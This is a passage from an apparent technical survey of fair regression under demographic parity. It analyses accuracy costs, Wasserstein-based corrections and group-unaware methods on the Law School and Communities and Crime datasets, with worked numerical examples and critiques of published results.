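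The philosophical paper *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) also traces concentrated crime to segregation, disinvestment and poor schools. It questions whether "the same town without segregation" describes anything definite, since removing segregation would change almost everything else about the town. Any estimate of what would happen if a town's racial make-up were different has a similar problem. People would have to move, which would affect the towns they left, but the standard methods assume that changing one town doesn't affect others.

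### From places to people

A correlation between towns may not hold between the people in them. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. In this invented example, three towns have 10,000 residents each, and a different resident of the town commits each crime.

| Town | Black residents | Crimes | Offenders per 1,000 black residents | Offenders per 1,000 other residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
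| North | 1,000 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 40 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| South | 5,000 | 60 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| All three | 9,000 | 120 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The crime rate rises in a straight line with the black share of residents, so the correlation across towns is 1. Yet black residents offend at about half the rate of their neighbours in every town, and at a lower rate overall. More black people happen to live in South, where both groups offend more than in North, perhaps because South has fewer jobs.

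Black people in these towns commit about a third fewer crimes per head than other residents, but a researcher with only the first three columns could conclude that they commit 11 times as many. In those columns, each extra percentage point of black residents goes with one more crime per 10,000 people. Extending that trend gives 1 crime per 1,000 residents in a town with no black residents and 11 in an all-black town. The researcher would reach the wrong conclusion by treating these figures as the two groups' offending rates.

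The Communities and Crime data contain only the equivalent of those first three columns. They are compatible with black residents having higher, equal or lower rates of offending than their neighbours, and adding more columns about the towns would not show which is true. The real crime counts are even harder to interpret than the invented ones because some offenders live elsewhere. A town with a busy shopping or nightlife district can have many crimes involving visitors, who add to the crime count but are not in the population used to calculate the crime rate.

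Fairness researchers sometimes treat data about places as if they described people. Makhlouf and colleagues also apply the counterfactual method of Kusner and colleagues to this dataset. For law students, the model's hidden variable stands for knowledge, but for communities they say it refers to "the criminality of the individual", even though each row describes a community. They report that changing race alters predictions most between white and black communities, and that predictions differ little between white communities and Hispanic or Asian ones. These results describe how a model treats places, and the hidden variable can at most be some unmeasured property of a place.

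### Faults in the crime and policing figures

About a tenth of the communities in the raw file have no violent crime rate, and these gaps are not random. Redmond left out communities that lacked a rape count, many of them in the Midwest, in states with a controversy over how to count rapes. Leaving them out may distort the relationship between race and crime in the data, because that relationship was probably different in the Midwest, where industrial cities combined severe segregation with heavy job losses. Excluding rape from the total everywhere would have kept more communities but given a narrower measure of violence.

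The remaining figures count only the crimes that police recorded, which are fewer than the crimes that occurred. If two towns each have 1,000 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, but the police record 60 percent of them in one town and 45 percent in the other, the data will show rates of 600 and 450.

The way crime is recorded could distort the racial gap in either direction. A textbook chapter on algorithmic fairness, *Chapter 7 People-Based ML Models*, describes a feedback loop in which more recorded crime brings more police, who then record more crime. This would inflate the figures for heavily policed black communities. But residents who distrust the police may report fewer assaults and robberies, which would make the figures too low. The feedback loop is probably weaker for violent crime than for drug offences, because victims or witnesses report many violent crimes, whereas police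 find most drug offences by looking for them. Murder has the most reliable counts of the four crimes in the total, but it makes up only a tiny part of that total.

Policing data could help to separate these possibilities, but they exist for only 319 of the 1,994 communities, mostly large ones. In those communities, violent crime has a correlation of just 0.15 with the number of officers per resident and 0.54 with the share of officers who are black. The second correlation probably reflects the make-up of the city, since cities with many black residents tend to employ more black officers. It does not show that black officers cause crime, and correlations between violent crime and the other columns do not establish causes either.

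Most researchers avoid the problem by deleting the police columns. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) removes the "highly incomplete" police block, along with racial and immigration figures and some other columns, and keeps 72 predictors. Le Quy and colleagues delete every column with missing values, but this leaves in one police column, the percentage of officers assigned to drug units, because the repository lists no missing values for it. Its median is 0, while the number of officers in those units is missing for 1,675 communities. Someone almost certainly filled the blanks with zeros. If so, the column mainly separates large police departments from communities that the survey did not cover, and its correlation of 0.35 with violent crime may have little to do with drug policing.

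## What does removing the gap cost in accuracy?

Making a model satisfy demographic parity usually makes it worse at predicting the recorded outcome. When the model may use group membership, a formula based on the groups' sizes and the distance between their predictions gives the smallest possible loss in accuracy. On the Law School data, this minimum loss is roughly a tenth of what a linear model gains over predicting the average for everyone. On the Communities and Crime data, the loss is several times larger, and in most published experiments it is between a third and a half of the gain.

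### The cheapest way to reach parity

Suppose a model already makes the best possible prediction for each person, which is the average outcome among people with the same features in the same group. Someone then shifts its predictions. The model's original errors average to zero among people with the same features and group, so on average they neither add to the shifts nor offset them, and

MSE of new predictions = MSE of original predictions + average squared shift.

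The cost of parity is therefore the smallest average squared shift that gives both groups the same distribution of predictions.

The shifts are smaller in squared distance when everyone keeps their rank within their group. For example, moving predictions of 1 and 2 to 3 and 4 gives a total squared distance of 4 + 4 = 8 if the order stays the same, but 9 + 1 = 10 if the two people change places.

It remains to choose the shared distribution. Let group A make up a share p of the population and group B the other 1 − p. At percentile t, the two groups' predictions are Q_A(t) and Q_B(t), a distance d apart. If both move to a common value q, the cost is p(Q_A(t) − q)² + (1 − p)(Q_B(t) − q)². This is smallest when q is the weighted average

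q(t) = p·Q_A(t) + (1 − p)·Q_B(t).

Group A then moves by (1 − p)d and group B by pd, at a cost of p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d². The average of d² over all percentiles is W2², so

lowest added MSE = p(1 − p) × W2².

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) proved the general version of this result in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*. It holds for any number of groups, as long as each group's predictions have a smooth distribution without ties. The shared distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter of the groups, a kind of average based on W2 distance. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently derived a similar result the same year.

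In an invented example, group A makes up 80 percent of a school and group B 20 percent. A model predicts a grade of 3.40 for a student in A and 3.20 for a student in B who has the same rank within their group. The best fair prediction for both is 0.8 × 3.40 + 0.2 × 3.20 = 3.36. This lowers the A student's prediction by 0.04 and raises the B student's by 0.16. The average squared shift, weighted by group size, is 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.0064, which equals 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.20².

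The smaller group's predictions move further so that fewer people's predictions have to move far. If both students' predictions moved to the midpoint, 3.30, the added error would be 0.0100. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) considers this and other choices of weights. Weighting each group by the other's share would bring both predictions to 3.24, close to the original B prediction, and raise the added error to 0.0208. Another advantage of weighting by group size is that the average prediction for the whole population stays the same. Here there are four A students for every B student, so four drops of 0.04 cancel one rise of 0.16.

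In practice nobody knows the best possible prediction, so Chzhen and colleagues start from any fitted model. For a new person, their program finds where the model's prediction ranks within that person's group, looks up the predictions at the same rank in every group, and averages them, weighting each by its group's share of the population. This adjustment requires people's features and group but not their outcomes, so an institution can apply it to an existing model without retraining it.

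### Applying the formula to the two datasets

The smallest increase in mean squared error (MSE) that removes the gap is p(1 − p) × W2², where p is one group's share of the data and W2 is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predictions. Generali Lince and colleagues report a W2 of 0.028 for a linear model on the Law School data, where 84.6 percent of students are white, so the smallest increase is 0.846 × 0.154 × 0.028², or about 0.0001. For the crime data, W2 is 0.310. Since p(1 − p) is largest when the groups are equal in size, at 0.25, the smallest increase is at most 0.25 × 0.310², or about 0.024.

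These figures mean little unless we compare them with how much the model improves on a constant prediction. On the law data, the linear model lowers the MSE from 0.0101 to 0.009, a gain of 0.0011, and parity would remove about 9 percent of that gain. On the crime data, the model lowers the MSE from 0.055 to 0.022, a gain of 0.033, and parity would remove up to 73 percent of it.

The law figure is the less certain of the two because the published MSE is rounded, and the loss could be from 6 to 17 percent of the gain. Better models lose a smaller share. A random forest has an MSE of 0.008 and a W2 of 0.026 on the law data, so it would lose about 4 percent of its gain.

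The share of the gain lost on the crime data is up to eight times the share lost on the law data, for two reasons. The crime gap is about twice as large relative to the spread of the model's predictions, and the loss depends on the square of that ratio, which accounts for a factor of four. Group sizes account for the other factor of two. Only 15 percent of the law students are non-white, so most predictions barely have to change, whereas the crime figure assumes the worst case of equal-sized groups. If the smaller group contained only 20 percent of communities, the loss at the same W2 would be 47 percent of the gain instead of 73 percent.

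Generali Lince and colleagues use a looser upper limit, W2² without the factor p(1 − p). It is valid but at least four times too high, which makes it uninformative on these datasets. For crime, it allows an added error of 0.096, almost three times the model's entire gain, but the true added error can never exceed that gain because a constant prediction also satisfies parity.

On the law data, they add a bound of 0.0009 to a starting error of about 0.010, get 0.0109, and conclude that the loss is practically invisible at two decimal places. But a model with an error of 0.0109 would be worse than the constant prediction, whose error is 0.0101. Rounding to two decimal places also hides the original model's improvement over the constant prediction.

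### What the experiments found

Generali Lince and colleagues also measured the errors of a group-aware correction, using a program called FAUST. They report the results both as multiples of the uncorrected error and as plain errors.

| Added error from parity, linear model | Law School | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Loose bound, W2² | 0.0009 (82% of gain) | 0.096 (291%) |
| Formula, p(1 − p)W2² | 0.0001 (9%) | at most 0.024 (73%) |
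| Measured, from the multiples | 0.0003 (25%) | 0.014 (43%) |
| Measured, from the plain errors | between 0 and 0.002 | 0.028 (85%) |

For law, the corrected error is 1.03 times the uncorrected one, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across ten random splits. This is compatible with the 1.01 that the formula implies. The errors themselves are 0.009 before correction and 0.010 after it, which fits a 3 percent increase only if the uncorrected error is at least 0.0092. The model's gain is then smaller than 0.0011, and parity removes a larger share of it, 11 to 17 percent by the formula and between a third and a half as measured.

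The two sets of crime results differ by more than rounding can explain. One gives the corrected error as 1.64 times the uncorrected error, or about 0.036. The other gives it directly as 0.050, which is 2.3 times the uncorrected error and not much better than the constant prediction's 0.055. The smaller figure is more believable because, in the directly reported errors for the linear model, the group-aware correction does worse than a version without access to group membership (0.050 against 0.045), although it has strictly more information. In the multiples it does better, as expected. The run with the larger error also left a larger gap, with a remaining W2 of 0.062 compared with about 0.040, so greater fairness doesn't explain its extra error.

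The corrected crime error is 0.037 for both random forests and gradient boosting, which is below the formula's maximum for each. Random forests lose 49 percent of their gain, and gradient boosting loses 47 percent.

Removing the gap can add more error than the formula gives, because a fitted model's predictions are not the best possible ones. Suppose the real average for B students like the one above is 3.10 and the model predicts 3.20. Raising the prediction to 3.36 moves it further from the real average. The B student's squared error goes from 0.01 to 0.0676, and the added error over both groups is 0.0128, twice what the formula gives. If a model instead exaggerates the difference between the groups, correcting it adds less error than the formula gives. Generali Lince and colleagues gave every method the same base model, apparently fitted without the group column, and such a model can easily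 misjudge a group's average. The correction also has to estimate each group's percentiles, which is hard with about 1,600 training communities.

Chzhen and colleagues tested their program on both datasets, averaging over 30 random splits. They divided the communities by the black share of residents into groups of 970 and 1,024, with mean rescaled crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13. W2, the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions, is at least the difference between their averages. If a model's average predictions match the two groups' mean crime rates, enforcing parity must add at least 0.25 × 0.22², or 0.012, to its MSE.

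| Model on the crime data | MSE before and after | KS before and after | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, regularised | 0.033, 0.041 | 0.55, 0.12 | 36% |
| Kernel regression | 0.024, 0.034 | 0.52, 0.09 | 32% |
| Random forest | 0.020, 0.033 | 0.45, 0.08 | 37% |

The figures in the last column use 0.055 as the error of a constant prediction. The random forest's increase of 0.013 is close to the minimum of 0.012. The increases for the two weaker models are somewhat smaller, partly because the correction did not remove the whole gap. Chzhen and colleagues tuned every model by choosing the setting with the lowest KS among those whose error was within 10 percent of the best, so even the "before" figures may include a small loss of accuracy.

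Their law results are harder to use. Correction raised the error by 32 to 40 percent, compared with 3 percent in Generali Lince and colleagues' experiments. The uncorrected linear model had an MSE of 0.107, ten times the constant prediction's error in the other paper, although both papers use 20,649 students and probably the same grade. Parity alone cannot explain the increase either. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, W2² cannot exceed KS, so with a KS of 0.15, parity can add at most 0.130 × 0.15, or 0.020, to the linear model's error. The error rose by 0.034, and the rest must come from a poor fit or a different scale.

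### Closing part of the gap

An institution that doesn't want to give up a third of its model's value can close part of the gap instead. Chzhen and Schreuder proved that the best compromise moves each prediction part of the way towards its fully fair value. If every prediction moves a share m of the way, W2 falls by the same share, but the added error is only m² of what full parity would add. Moving halfway therefore halves W2 with a quarter of the added error. On the crime data, that is at most 0.006, or 18 percent of the linear model's gain.

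Chzhen and Schreuder express the same result through W2², which they call unfairness. To reduce it to a fraction α of its original value, the prediction should be

√α × (original prediction) + (1 − √α) × (fully fair prediction),

and the added error is (1 − √α)² of the full cost. Halving the unfairness costs only about 8.5 percent as much as removing it. That sounds like a remarkable bargain, but halving W2² reduces W2 itself by only 29 percent.

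Partial correction also does less for an institution that selects everyone above a cut-off. In the earlier example, a model predicts 0.50 for everyone in group A and 0.49 for everyone in group B. Removing half of that gap halves W2, but KS stays at 1 until the gap is completely removed.

Generali Lince and colleagues compare this approach with a penalty on total variation, which measures how much of the two groups' distributions fails to overlap. Under this penalty, bringing two predictions closer together achieves nothing unless they become equal. The best predictor therefore merges some pairs of people completely and leaves the others alone. It merges a pair if doing so costs no more than a chosen limit λ:

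p(1 − p)d² ≤ λ.

The difference appears if each group in the earlier example has a second student, so that each student makes up half of a group. With λ set to 0.01, the total variation method merges two students only if their predictions are at most 0.25 apart.

| Student | Original | Halfway to parity | Full parity | Total variation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, upper half | 3.70 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.70 |
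| A, lower half | 3.40 | 3.38 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| B, upper half | 3.30 | 3.46 | 3.62 | 3.38 |
| B, lower half | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| **Added MSE** | | **0.0040** | **0.0160** | **0.0008** |

The total variation method merges the top B student with the bottom A student instead of pairing students by rank. It chooses this merger because it loses the least accuracy. The other two students keep their original predictions, which are 0.50 apart, so the lowest prediction does not rise.

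Generali Lince and colleagues associate the Wasserstein approach with egalitarianism, because it changes everyone's prediction a little, and the total variation approach with the view that what matters is for people to have enough. The second comparison is strained, because someone who wants everyone to have enough would begin with the people who have least, whereas this method begins with those whose gap can be closed with the least loss of accuracy. In their experiments on real data, the Wasserstein approach also gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness when they measured unfairness by total variation. In theory, a predictor designed for that measure should do better, so estimation error probably outweighed its advantage.

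### Earlier measures of the price

Before these formulas existed, researchers measured the trade-off by experiment. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, defined the price of fairness as

PoF(α) = lowest MSE with unfairness at most α times the original ÷ lowest MSE without that limit.

A price of 1.10 means that the restriction raises the error by 10 percent. The unfairness measure compares predictions for pairs of people from different groups and gives more weight to pairs with similar outcomes, so it is closer in spirit to equalized odds than to demographic parity. The individual version penalizes every difference within a pair, while the group version lets differences in opposite directions cancel. If a model favours the member of group A by 0.1 in one pair and the member of group B by 0.1 in another pair of equal weight, the individual penalty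 is 0.01 and the group penalty is zero.

Berk and colleagues compared how much accuracy was lost to fairness limits on six datasets. As they tightened the limit, the loss grew steadily on Communities and Crime and on Law School, but only mildly on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and on a dataset about prison sentences. Enforcing individual fairness usually reduced accuracy more than enforcing group fairness. Fitting a separate model to each group rarely helped much, partly because the separate models overfitted. On the Law School data, however, separate models considerably reduced the accuracy lost to group fairness.

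However, these results have little bearing on the racial gaps. On the Law School data, Berk and colleagues compared men with women and predicted bar passage. On the crime data, they say they compared the percentages of black, white, Indian, Asian and Hispanic residents, but the columns they name, such as "blackPerCap", hold each group's per-person income. If they used those columns, their 227 minority communities are those where black residents' rescaled income exceeds that of every other group.

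The price of fairness also understates how much predictive value weak models lose when they are corrected. A constant prediction satisfies both of Berk and colleagues' conditions as well as demographic parity, so the price can never exceed the constant's error divided by the model's. For the linear models above, that limit is 0.0101/0.009, or 1.12, for the law data and 0.055/0.022, or 2.5, for the crime data. A price of 1.12 on the law data seems modest, but it would mean that the model had lost all its predictive value.

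Later work moved towards demographic parity. In 2018 Komiyama and colleagues limited the correlation between predictions and the protected attributes, a weaker condition than parity, which restricts the whole distribution of predictions. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu limited KS instead. They turned the regression into a series of classification problems, one for each possible cut-off, and solved those with existing methods. They argued that a number is more useful than a yes-or-no prediction when a person makes the final decision.

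In Chzhen and colleagues' comparison, the 2019 method with random forests reduced KS on the crime data from 0.45 to 0.13 and raised the MSE from 0.020 to 0.029. The barycenter method reached a KS of 0.08 with an MSE of 0.033. On the law data, the 2019 method reached a KS of 0.04 with an MSE of 0.050, and the barycenter method reached a KS of 0.02 with an MSE of 0.064. The barycenter method got closer to parity on both datasets but lost more accuracy, so these results do not show that either method is better overall.

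### Less disparity at nearly the same accuracy

All these methods set a fairness target and then measure the accuracy lost in meeting it. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, start instead with an acceptable loss of accuracy, such as 1 percent more error than an existing model. They then search all the models within that limit for the one with the least disparity. They argue that institutions often find it easier to say how much performance they can give up than how much disparity they should accept.

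The search can succeed because models with nearly equal overall accuracy often make different predictions for the same people. Coston and colleagues search by adapting the technique of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu. They usually measure disparity as a difference between group averages, which is less demanding than full parity. They tested the method on credit and criminal justice data, not on Law School or Communities and Crime. The risk scores in the COMPAS criminal justice dataset come from a commercial tool of the same name, which had a larger disparity between black and white defendants than any of the comparably accurate models they considered.

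Such a finding can matter legally, because American law in several areas requires an institution to show a business necessity for a practice that harms one group more than another. Coston and colleagues point out that this defence is hard to sustain if an equally accurate model with less disparity exists.

The partial-correction formula gives a rough estimate of how much of W2 could be removed by letting error rise 1 percent, if the model could use group membership. On the law data, 1 percent of the linear model's error is 0.00009. This is almost the full increase in error that parity requires, so it would remove about 94 percent of W2. On the crime data, 1 percent is 0.00022, which in the worst case would remove only about 10 percent. A law school could not easily defend its gap in predictions on grounds of accuracy. A user of the crime model would have a stronger argument, at least if predicting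 recorded crime is a legitimate aim.

Sometimes a more accurate model reduces disparity without any fairness method. On the law data, gradient boosting had both a lower error and a lower KS than the linear model.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Every loss of accuracy reported so far is an increase in error against the recorded outcome. Berk and colleagues openly treat that outcome as the "ground truth" about a person's merit. Critics object that if the record is unfair, a model loses "accuracy" simply by no longer copying the unfairness. In Chzhen and colleagues' main example, for instance, the model predicts market salaries, which they say may be discriminatory, and the measured loss of accuracy from parity is the distance between the fair salaries and the market ones.

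Suppose that, of the two original students, the A student's recorded average of 3.40 is right but biased grading has lowered the B student's. The table gives the average squared error measured against the grades they deserved, ignoring random variation.

| Share of the gap due to bias | Grade B deserved | Error before parity | Error after parity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.20 | 0 | 0.0064 | +0.0064 |
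| Half | 3.30 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0 |
| All | 3.40 | 0.0080 | 0.0016 | −0.0064 |

If bias accounts for the same share b of the gap at every rank, the general formula is

change in true MSE = (1 − 2b) × p(1 − p) × W2².

Enforcing parity makes predictions more accurate when bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap, regardless of group sizes. If bias accounts for the whole gap, accuracy against the true outcomes improves by as much as accuracy against the recorded outcomes falls.

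Defenders of the usual measure can reply that a gap alone is not evidence of bias. Without an independent estimate of b, the objection could be used to excuse any loss of accuracy. Some uses also depend on the recorded outcome itself. A graduate who fails the bar exam can't practise law, even if the exam is unfair, and a school that wants to offer extra teaching needs to know who is likely to fail. If there is good evidence of bias, correcting the recorded outcome is more precise than imposing parity, which removes the whole gap whether bias caused a tenth of it or all of it.

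For the crime data, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. If heavier policing inflates the recorded gap, parity reduces accuracy by less than measured. If under-reporting shrinks the gap instead, b is negative and the reduction is larger than measured. With b at −0.25, the true reduction would be 1.5 times the measured one.

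## What changes when the model cannot see the group?

Deleting the race column usually leaves much of the disparity in place, but a model can reach demographic parity without using anyone's race at prediction time. It has to rely on how strongly a person's other features point to one group, and it usually loses more accuracy than a model that can use race. On the Communities and Crime data, reaching parity removes a little under half of the model's gain over a constant prediction when the model can use race, and about 60 or 70 percent when it cannot. On the Law School data, the extra loss is too small to measure reliably.

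Generali Lince and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, A and B, in which each person has one feature, x, that exactly equals the outcome. Values of x run evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in group B. A model that predicts x makes no errors and never uses the group label, but its predictions average 0.5 in A and 0.75 in B. The linear models that produced large gaps on the two real datasets did not use the group label either.

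### Why the label may be unavailable

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) cites an American rule that, at the time, barred lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, except when lenders needed the information to test their compliance with fair-lending law. The European Union's data protection regulation also sets stricter conditions for collecting and using such information. A lender could therefore be required to treat groups fairly without knowing which applicants belonged to each group.

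Divol and Gaucher (2024) add in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that the group label may be missing when a model makes its prediction. Chzhen and colleagues, who proved the formula for the group-aware correction that loses the least accuracy, left this case to future work in 2020.

Most methods for group-unaware prediction still need the group label for some past cases, so a lender with no records of race could not use them. A law school that may not consider an applicant's race could still use them if it knows the race of its former students.

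### Why guessing the group is not enough

One remedy is to guess each person's group from the other features and then apply the group-aware correction. In the example, anyone with x up to 0.5 must belong to A. Above 0.5, members of B are twice as common as members of A, so the best guess is B.

The group-aware correction predicts 0.75x + 0.25 for members of A and 1.5x − 0.5 for members of B, which spreads both groups' predictions evenly from 0.25 to 1. With guessed labels, the half of group A with x above 0.5 gets B's formula. Half of group B then has a prediction above 0.625, but only a quarter of group A does, so KS falls from 0.50 to 0.25 instead of to zero.

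Using the probability of each group instead of guessing one does not help. A person with x above 0.5 has a one-in-three chance of belonging to A, so the model could average the two formulas, giving A's a weight of one third and the other a weight of two thirds. In the example, this leaves a KS of 0.30.

Requiring parity between the guessed groups can also fail, as Generali Lince and colleagues show with a second example. The distributions of predictions match perfectly between the guessed groups, but 40 percent of one real group and 60 percent of the other have predictions between 0.30 and 0.55. This gap arises because the wrong guesses are not random. Every member of the first group whom the model assigns to the second has an unusually high value of x.

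### The best fair prediction without the label

Divol and Gaucher worked out the most accurate group-unaware prediction that satisfies demographic parity for two groups. It depends on only two numbers for each person. One is η, the ordinary best prediction from the person's features. The other, Δ, measures how strongly those features point to one group:

Δ(x) = P(A given x) / P(A) − P(B given x) / P(B).

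Δ is positive for features more common in A, negative for features more common in B, and zero for features equally common in both. Δ also equals the share of A with the features minus the share of B with them, all divided by the share of the whole population with them. In the example, values of x up to 0.5 occur in half of A, none of B and a quarter of the population, so Δ = (0.5 − 0)/0.25 = 2. Higher values occur in half of A, all of B and three quarters of the population, so Δ = (0.5 − 1)/0.75 = −2/3.

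Demographic parity holds exactly when Δ averages to zero among the people who receive any given prediction. One person with Δ = 2 therefore has to share a prediction with three people whose Δ is −2/3. Take one person with x = 0.2 and three with x = 0.7. The shared prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, (0.2 + 3 × 0.7)/4 = 0.575. In general, if two kinds of people have ordinary predictions η₁ and η₂, the shared prediction is

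(|Δ₂|·η₁ + |Δ₁|·η₂) / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|).

The person whose features point more strongly to a group moves further. Anyone with Δ = 0 keeps the ordinary prediction.

Optimal transport determines which people should share a prediction. In the example, it pairs each x that is at most 0.5 with x + 0.5, which gives the last row of this table.

| Correction | Prediction for x up to 0.5 | Prediction for x above 0.5 | KS | Added MSE |
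|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | x | 0.50 | 0 |
| Group-aware | 0.75x + 0.25 | A: 0.75x + 0.25; B: 1.5x − 0.5 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Group-aware, with guessed labels | 0.75x + 0.25 | 1.5x − 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Best group-unaware | x + 0.375 | x − 0.125 | 0 | 0.047 |

The model can reach parity without the group label here, but it loses more than twice as much accuracy as it would with the label. It also ranks some members of A in the wrong order. A member of A with x = 0.5 gets a prediction of 0.875, while one with x = 0.9 gets only 0.775 despite having the better outcome. This happens because the correction lowers the predictions for everyone whose features are typical of B.

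Divol and Gaucher prove that such reversals are unavoidable whenever the ordinary prediction violates parity and no set of features reveals a person's group with certainty. Suppose a fair prediction kept everyone's rank within each group. People with the same features get the same prediction whichever group they are in, and under parity that prediction has the same rank in both groups. The ordinary prediction for those features would then also have the same rank in both groups. If this is true for all features, the ordinary predictions already satisfy parity, which contradicts the starting assumption. The group-aware correction avoids reversals because it can use a different formula for each group.

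The people harmed can include well-qualified members of the group that the correction is supposed to help, if their features resemble those of the other group. Features unrelated to the outcome can also change a prediction if they help to reveal the group. Divol and Gaucher describe this as indirect disparate treatment, meaning that the model treats people according to their apparent race instead of their recorded race. A rule that forbids only the use of a race column would allow it. If the rule is meant to stop race from influencing how an institution treats individuals, the group-unaware correction arguably defeats that purpose, and it is less accurate than a correction that uses the column.

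With the group label, a school can calculate one fair score for each applicant and apply any cut-off. The resulting yes-or-no decisions are the most accurate fair ones for some weighting of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Without the label, this works only if the best fair rules are nested, meaning that a strict rule never accepts an applicant whom a more lenient rule rejects. Divol and Gaucher construct cases where the rules are not nested, so the best fair score gives worse decisions at some cut-off than a rule designed for that cut-off.

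### Three programs

The group-unaware version of FAUST, the program of Generali Lince and colleagues, estimates this solution from data:

1. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the features and another that estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group.
2. Calculate Δ for everyone in a sample, and separate the people with positive Δ from those with negative Δ.
3. Weight each person by the size of Δ, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1 on each side.
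4. For every pair with one person from each side, calculate the cost of giving them the same prediction, (η₁ − η₂)² / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|).
5. Use optimal transport to find the matching with the lowest total cost. One person may have several partners.
6. Set each person's target to the average of the predictions shared with those partners.
7. Train a random forest to predict the targets from η and Δ, so that the correction also works for new people.

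Only the first two steps use group labels, and predicting for a new person doesn't require one. An institution that has an imperfect indicator of group at prediction time can include it as another feature. The more reliable the indicator, the closer the result comes to the group-aware correction.

FairReg, from *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, restricts predictions to a grid of evenly spaced values. It gives each person a probability for every value and draws the prediction at random, so two people with identical features can get different predictions. At first, the value closest to the ordinary prediction is the most likely. The program then adjusts penalties and bonuses, which depend on a person's estimated group probabilities, until the groups receive each value about equally often. This step needs only people's features and can process them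 one person at a time without storing them. The paper proves that if the models that produce the ordinary predictions and the group probabilities are accurate, the remaining unfairness and the excess error both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of people processed.

*FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) adapts methods that add a fairness penalty during training. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a separate correction to add to the model's output. In the version that Generali Lince and colleagues tested, a small neural network calculates the correction from the features. Its training balances prediction error against a measure of the difference between the two groups' predictions. The approach works with many definitions of fairness, whereas FAUST and FairReg are built for demographic parity.

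FAUST takes 0.35 seconds to train on the crime data and 31 seconds on the law data, compared with 10 and 110 seconds for FairReg. FRAPPÉ takes less than a quarter of a second on both.

### Results on the two datasets

Generali Lince and colleagues set every method to remove as much of the gap as it could, and averaged the results over ten random splits. In the table, 1.00 is the uncorrected linear model's error or W2. The last column shows what share of that model's improvement over a constant prediction the correction removes.

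| Method | Law: MSE | Law: remaining W2 | Crime: MSE | Crime: remaining W2 | Crime: gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST, group-unaware | 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.90 | 0.09 | 60% |
| FairReg | 1.06 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 67% |
| FRAPPÉ | 1.52 | 0.68 | 2.37 | 0.35 | 91% |
| Firm guess of group | 1.03 | 0.37 | 1.71 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Guess weighted by probability | 1.02 | 0.46 | 1.49 | 0.27 | 33% |
| FAUST, group-aware | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 43% |

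FAUST removes about nine tenths of W2 on both datasets without the group label. It is more accurate than FairReg, but by no more than the variation between splits, and the two do equally well on KS. FairReg limits how often the groups receive different values but not how far apart those values are, and W2 depends on both. (The paper's caption for the crime results gives slightly different figures from the table, including 0.20 instead of 0.17 for FairReg's remaining W2.)

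FRAPPÉ does badly in this test. On the law data, it has an MSE of 1.52 and still leaves two thirds of W2, while a constant prediction would satisfy parity perfectly with an MSE of about 1.12. Generali Lince and colleagues found that FRAPPÉ's training became unstable at the high penalties needed for full parity. Ţifrea and colleagues report good trade-offs in their own experiments, so the poor result may be due more to these extreme settings than to the method itself.

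Methods that guess the group lose less accuracy but leave between a quarter and a half of W2. This can be a reasonable trade-off. The error added by a partial correction grows roughly with the square of how far it moves predictions toward parity, so a partial FAUST correction that left 27 percent of W2 on the crime data would have an MSE of about 1.58. The probability-weighted guess has an MSE of 1.49, with a standard deviation of 0.10. However, guessing can't get much closer to parity, even if an institution is willing to give up more accuracy.

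For crime, the extra loss from leaving out the label also depends on the underlying model. With random forests, full correction removes 71 percent of the gain if the label is unavailable and 49 percent if it is available. With gradient boosting, the figures are 59 and 47 percent. For law, the MSE multiples of 1.05 and 1.03 each have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the difference between them could easily be noise.

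FAUST also depends on good estimates of group probabilities. When Generali Lince and colleagues added random noise to these estimates, the remaining W2 rose while the prediction error barely changed. An institution that monitored only accuracy would not notice that the correction had stopped working.

### When features barely reveal the group

Generali Lince and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a parameter γ sets the strength of group confounding. Half of the simulated people have Z = 1 and the other half Z = −1, according to their group. Each person has two features:

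- X₁ = γZ + √(1 − γ²) × noise
- X₂ = noise

The outcome is 2X₁ − X₂ plus further noise with variance 0.25. The best ordinary prediction is therefore 2X₁ − X₂, and its MSE is 0.25 for any γ.

At γ = 0.5, X₁ averages 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other, so the mean predictions are 1 and −1, a gap of 2. Because the two distributions of predictions have the same shape, a group-aware correction can match them by lowering every prediction in the first group by 1 and raising every prediction in the second by 1. This raises the MSE by 1, to 1.25.

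Without the label, the cost is nearly four times as high. For any prediction, the difference between the two group averages equals the average of prediction × Δ over the whole population. To close a gap of g, the shifts must therefore satisfy

average of (shift × Δ) = g.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average squared shift must then be at least g² divided by the average of Δ². That average equals R/(p(1 − p)), where p is one group's share of the population and R is the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. R is 0 if the features reveal nothing about the group and 1 if they reveal it completely. So

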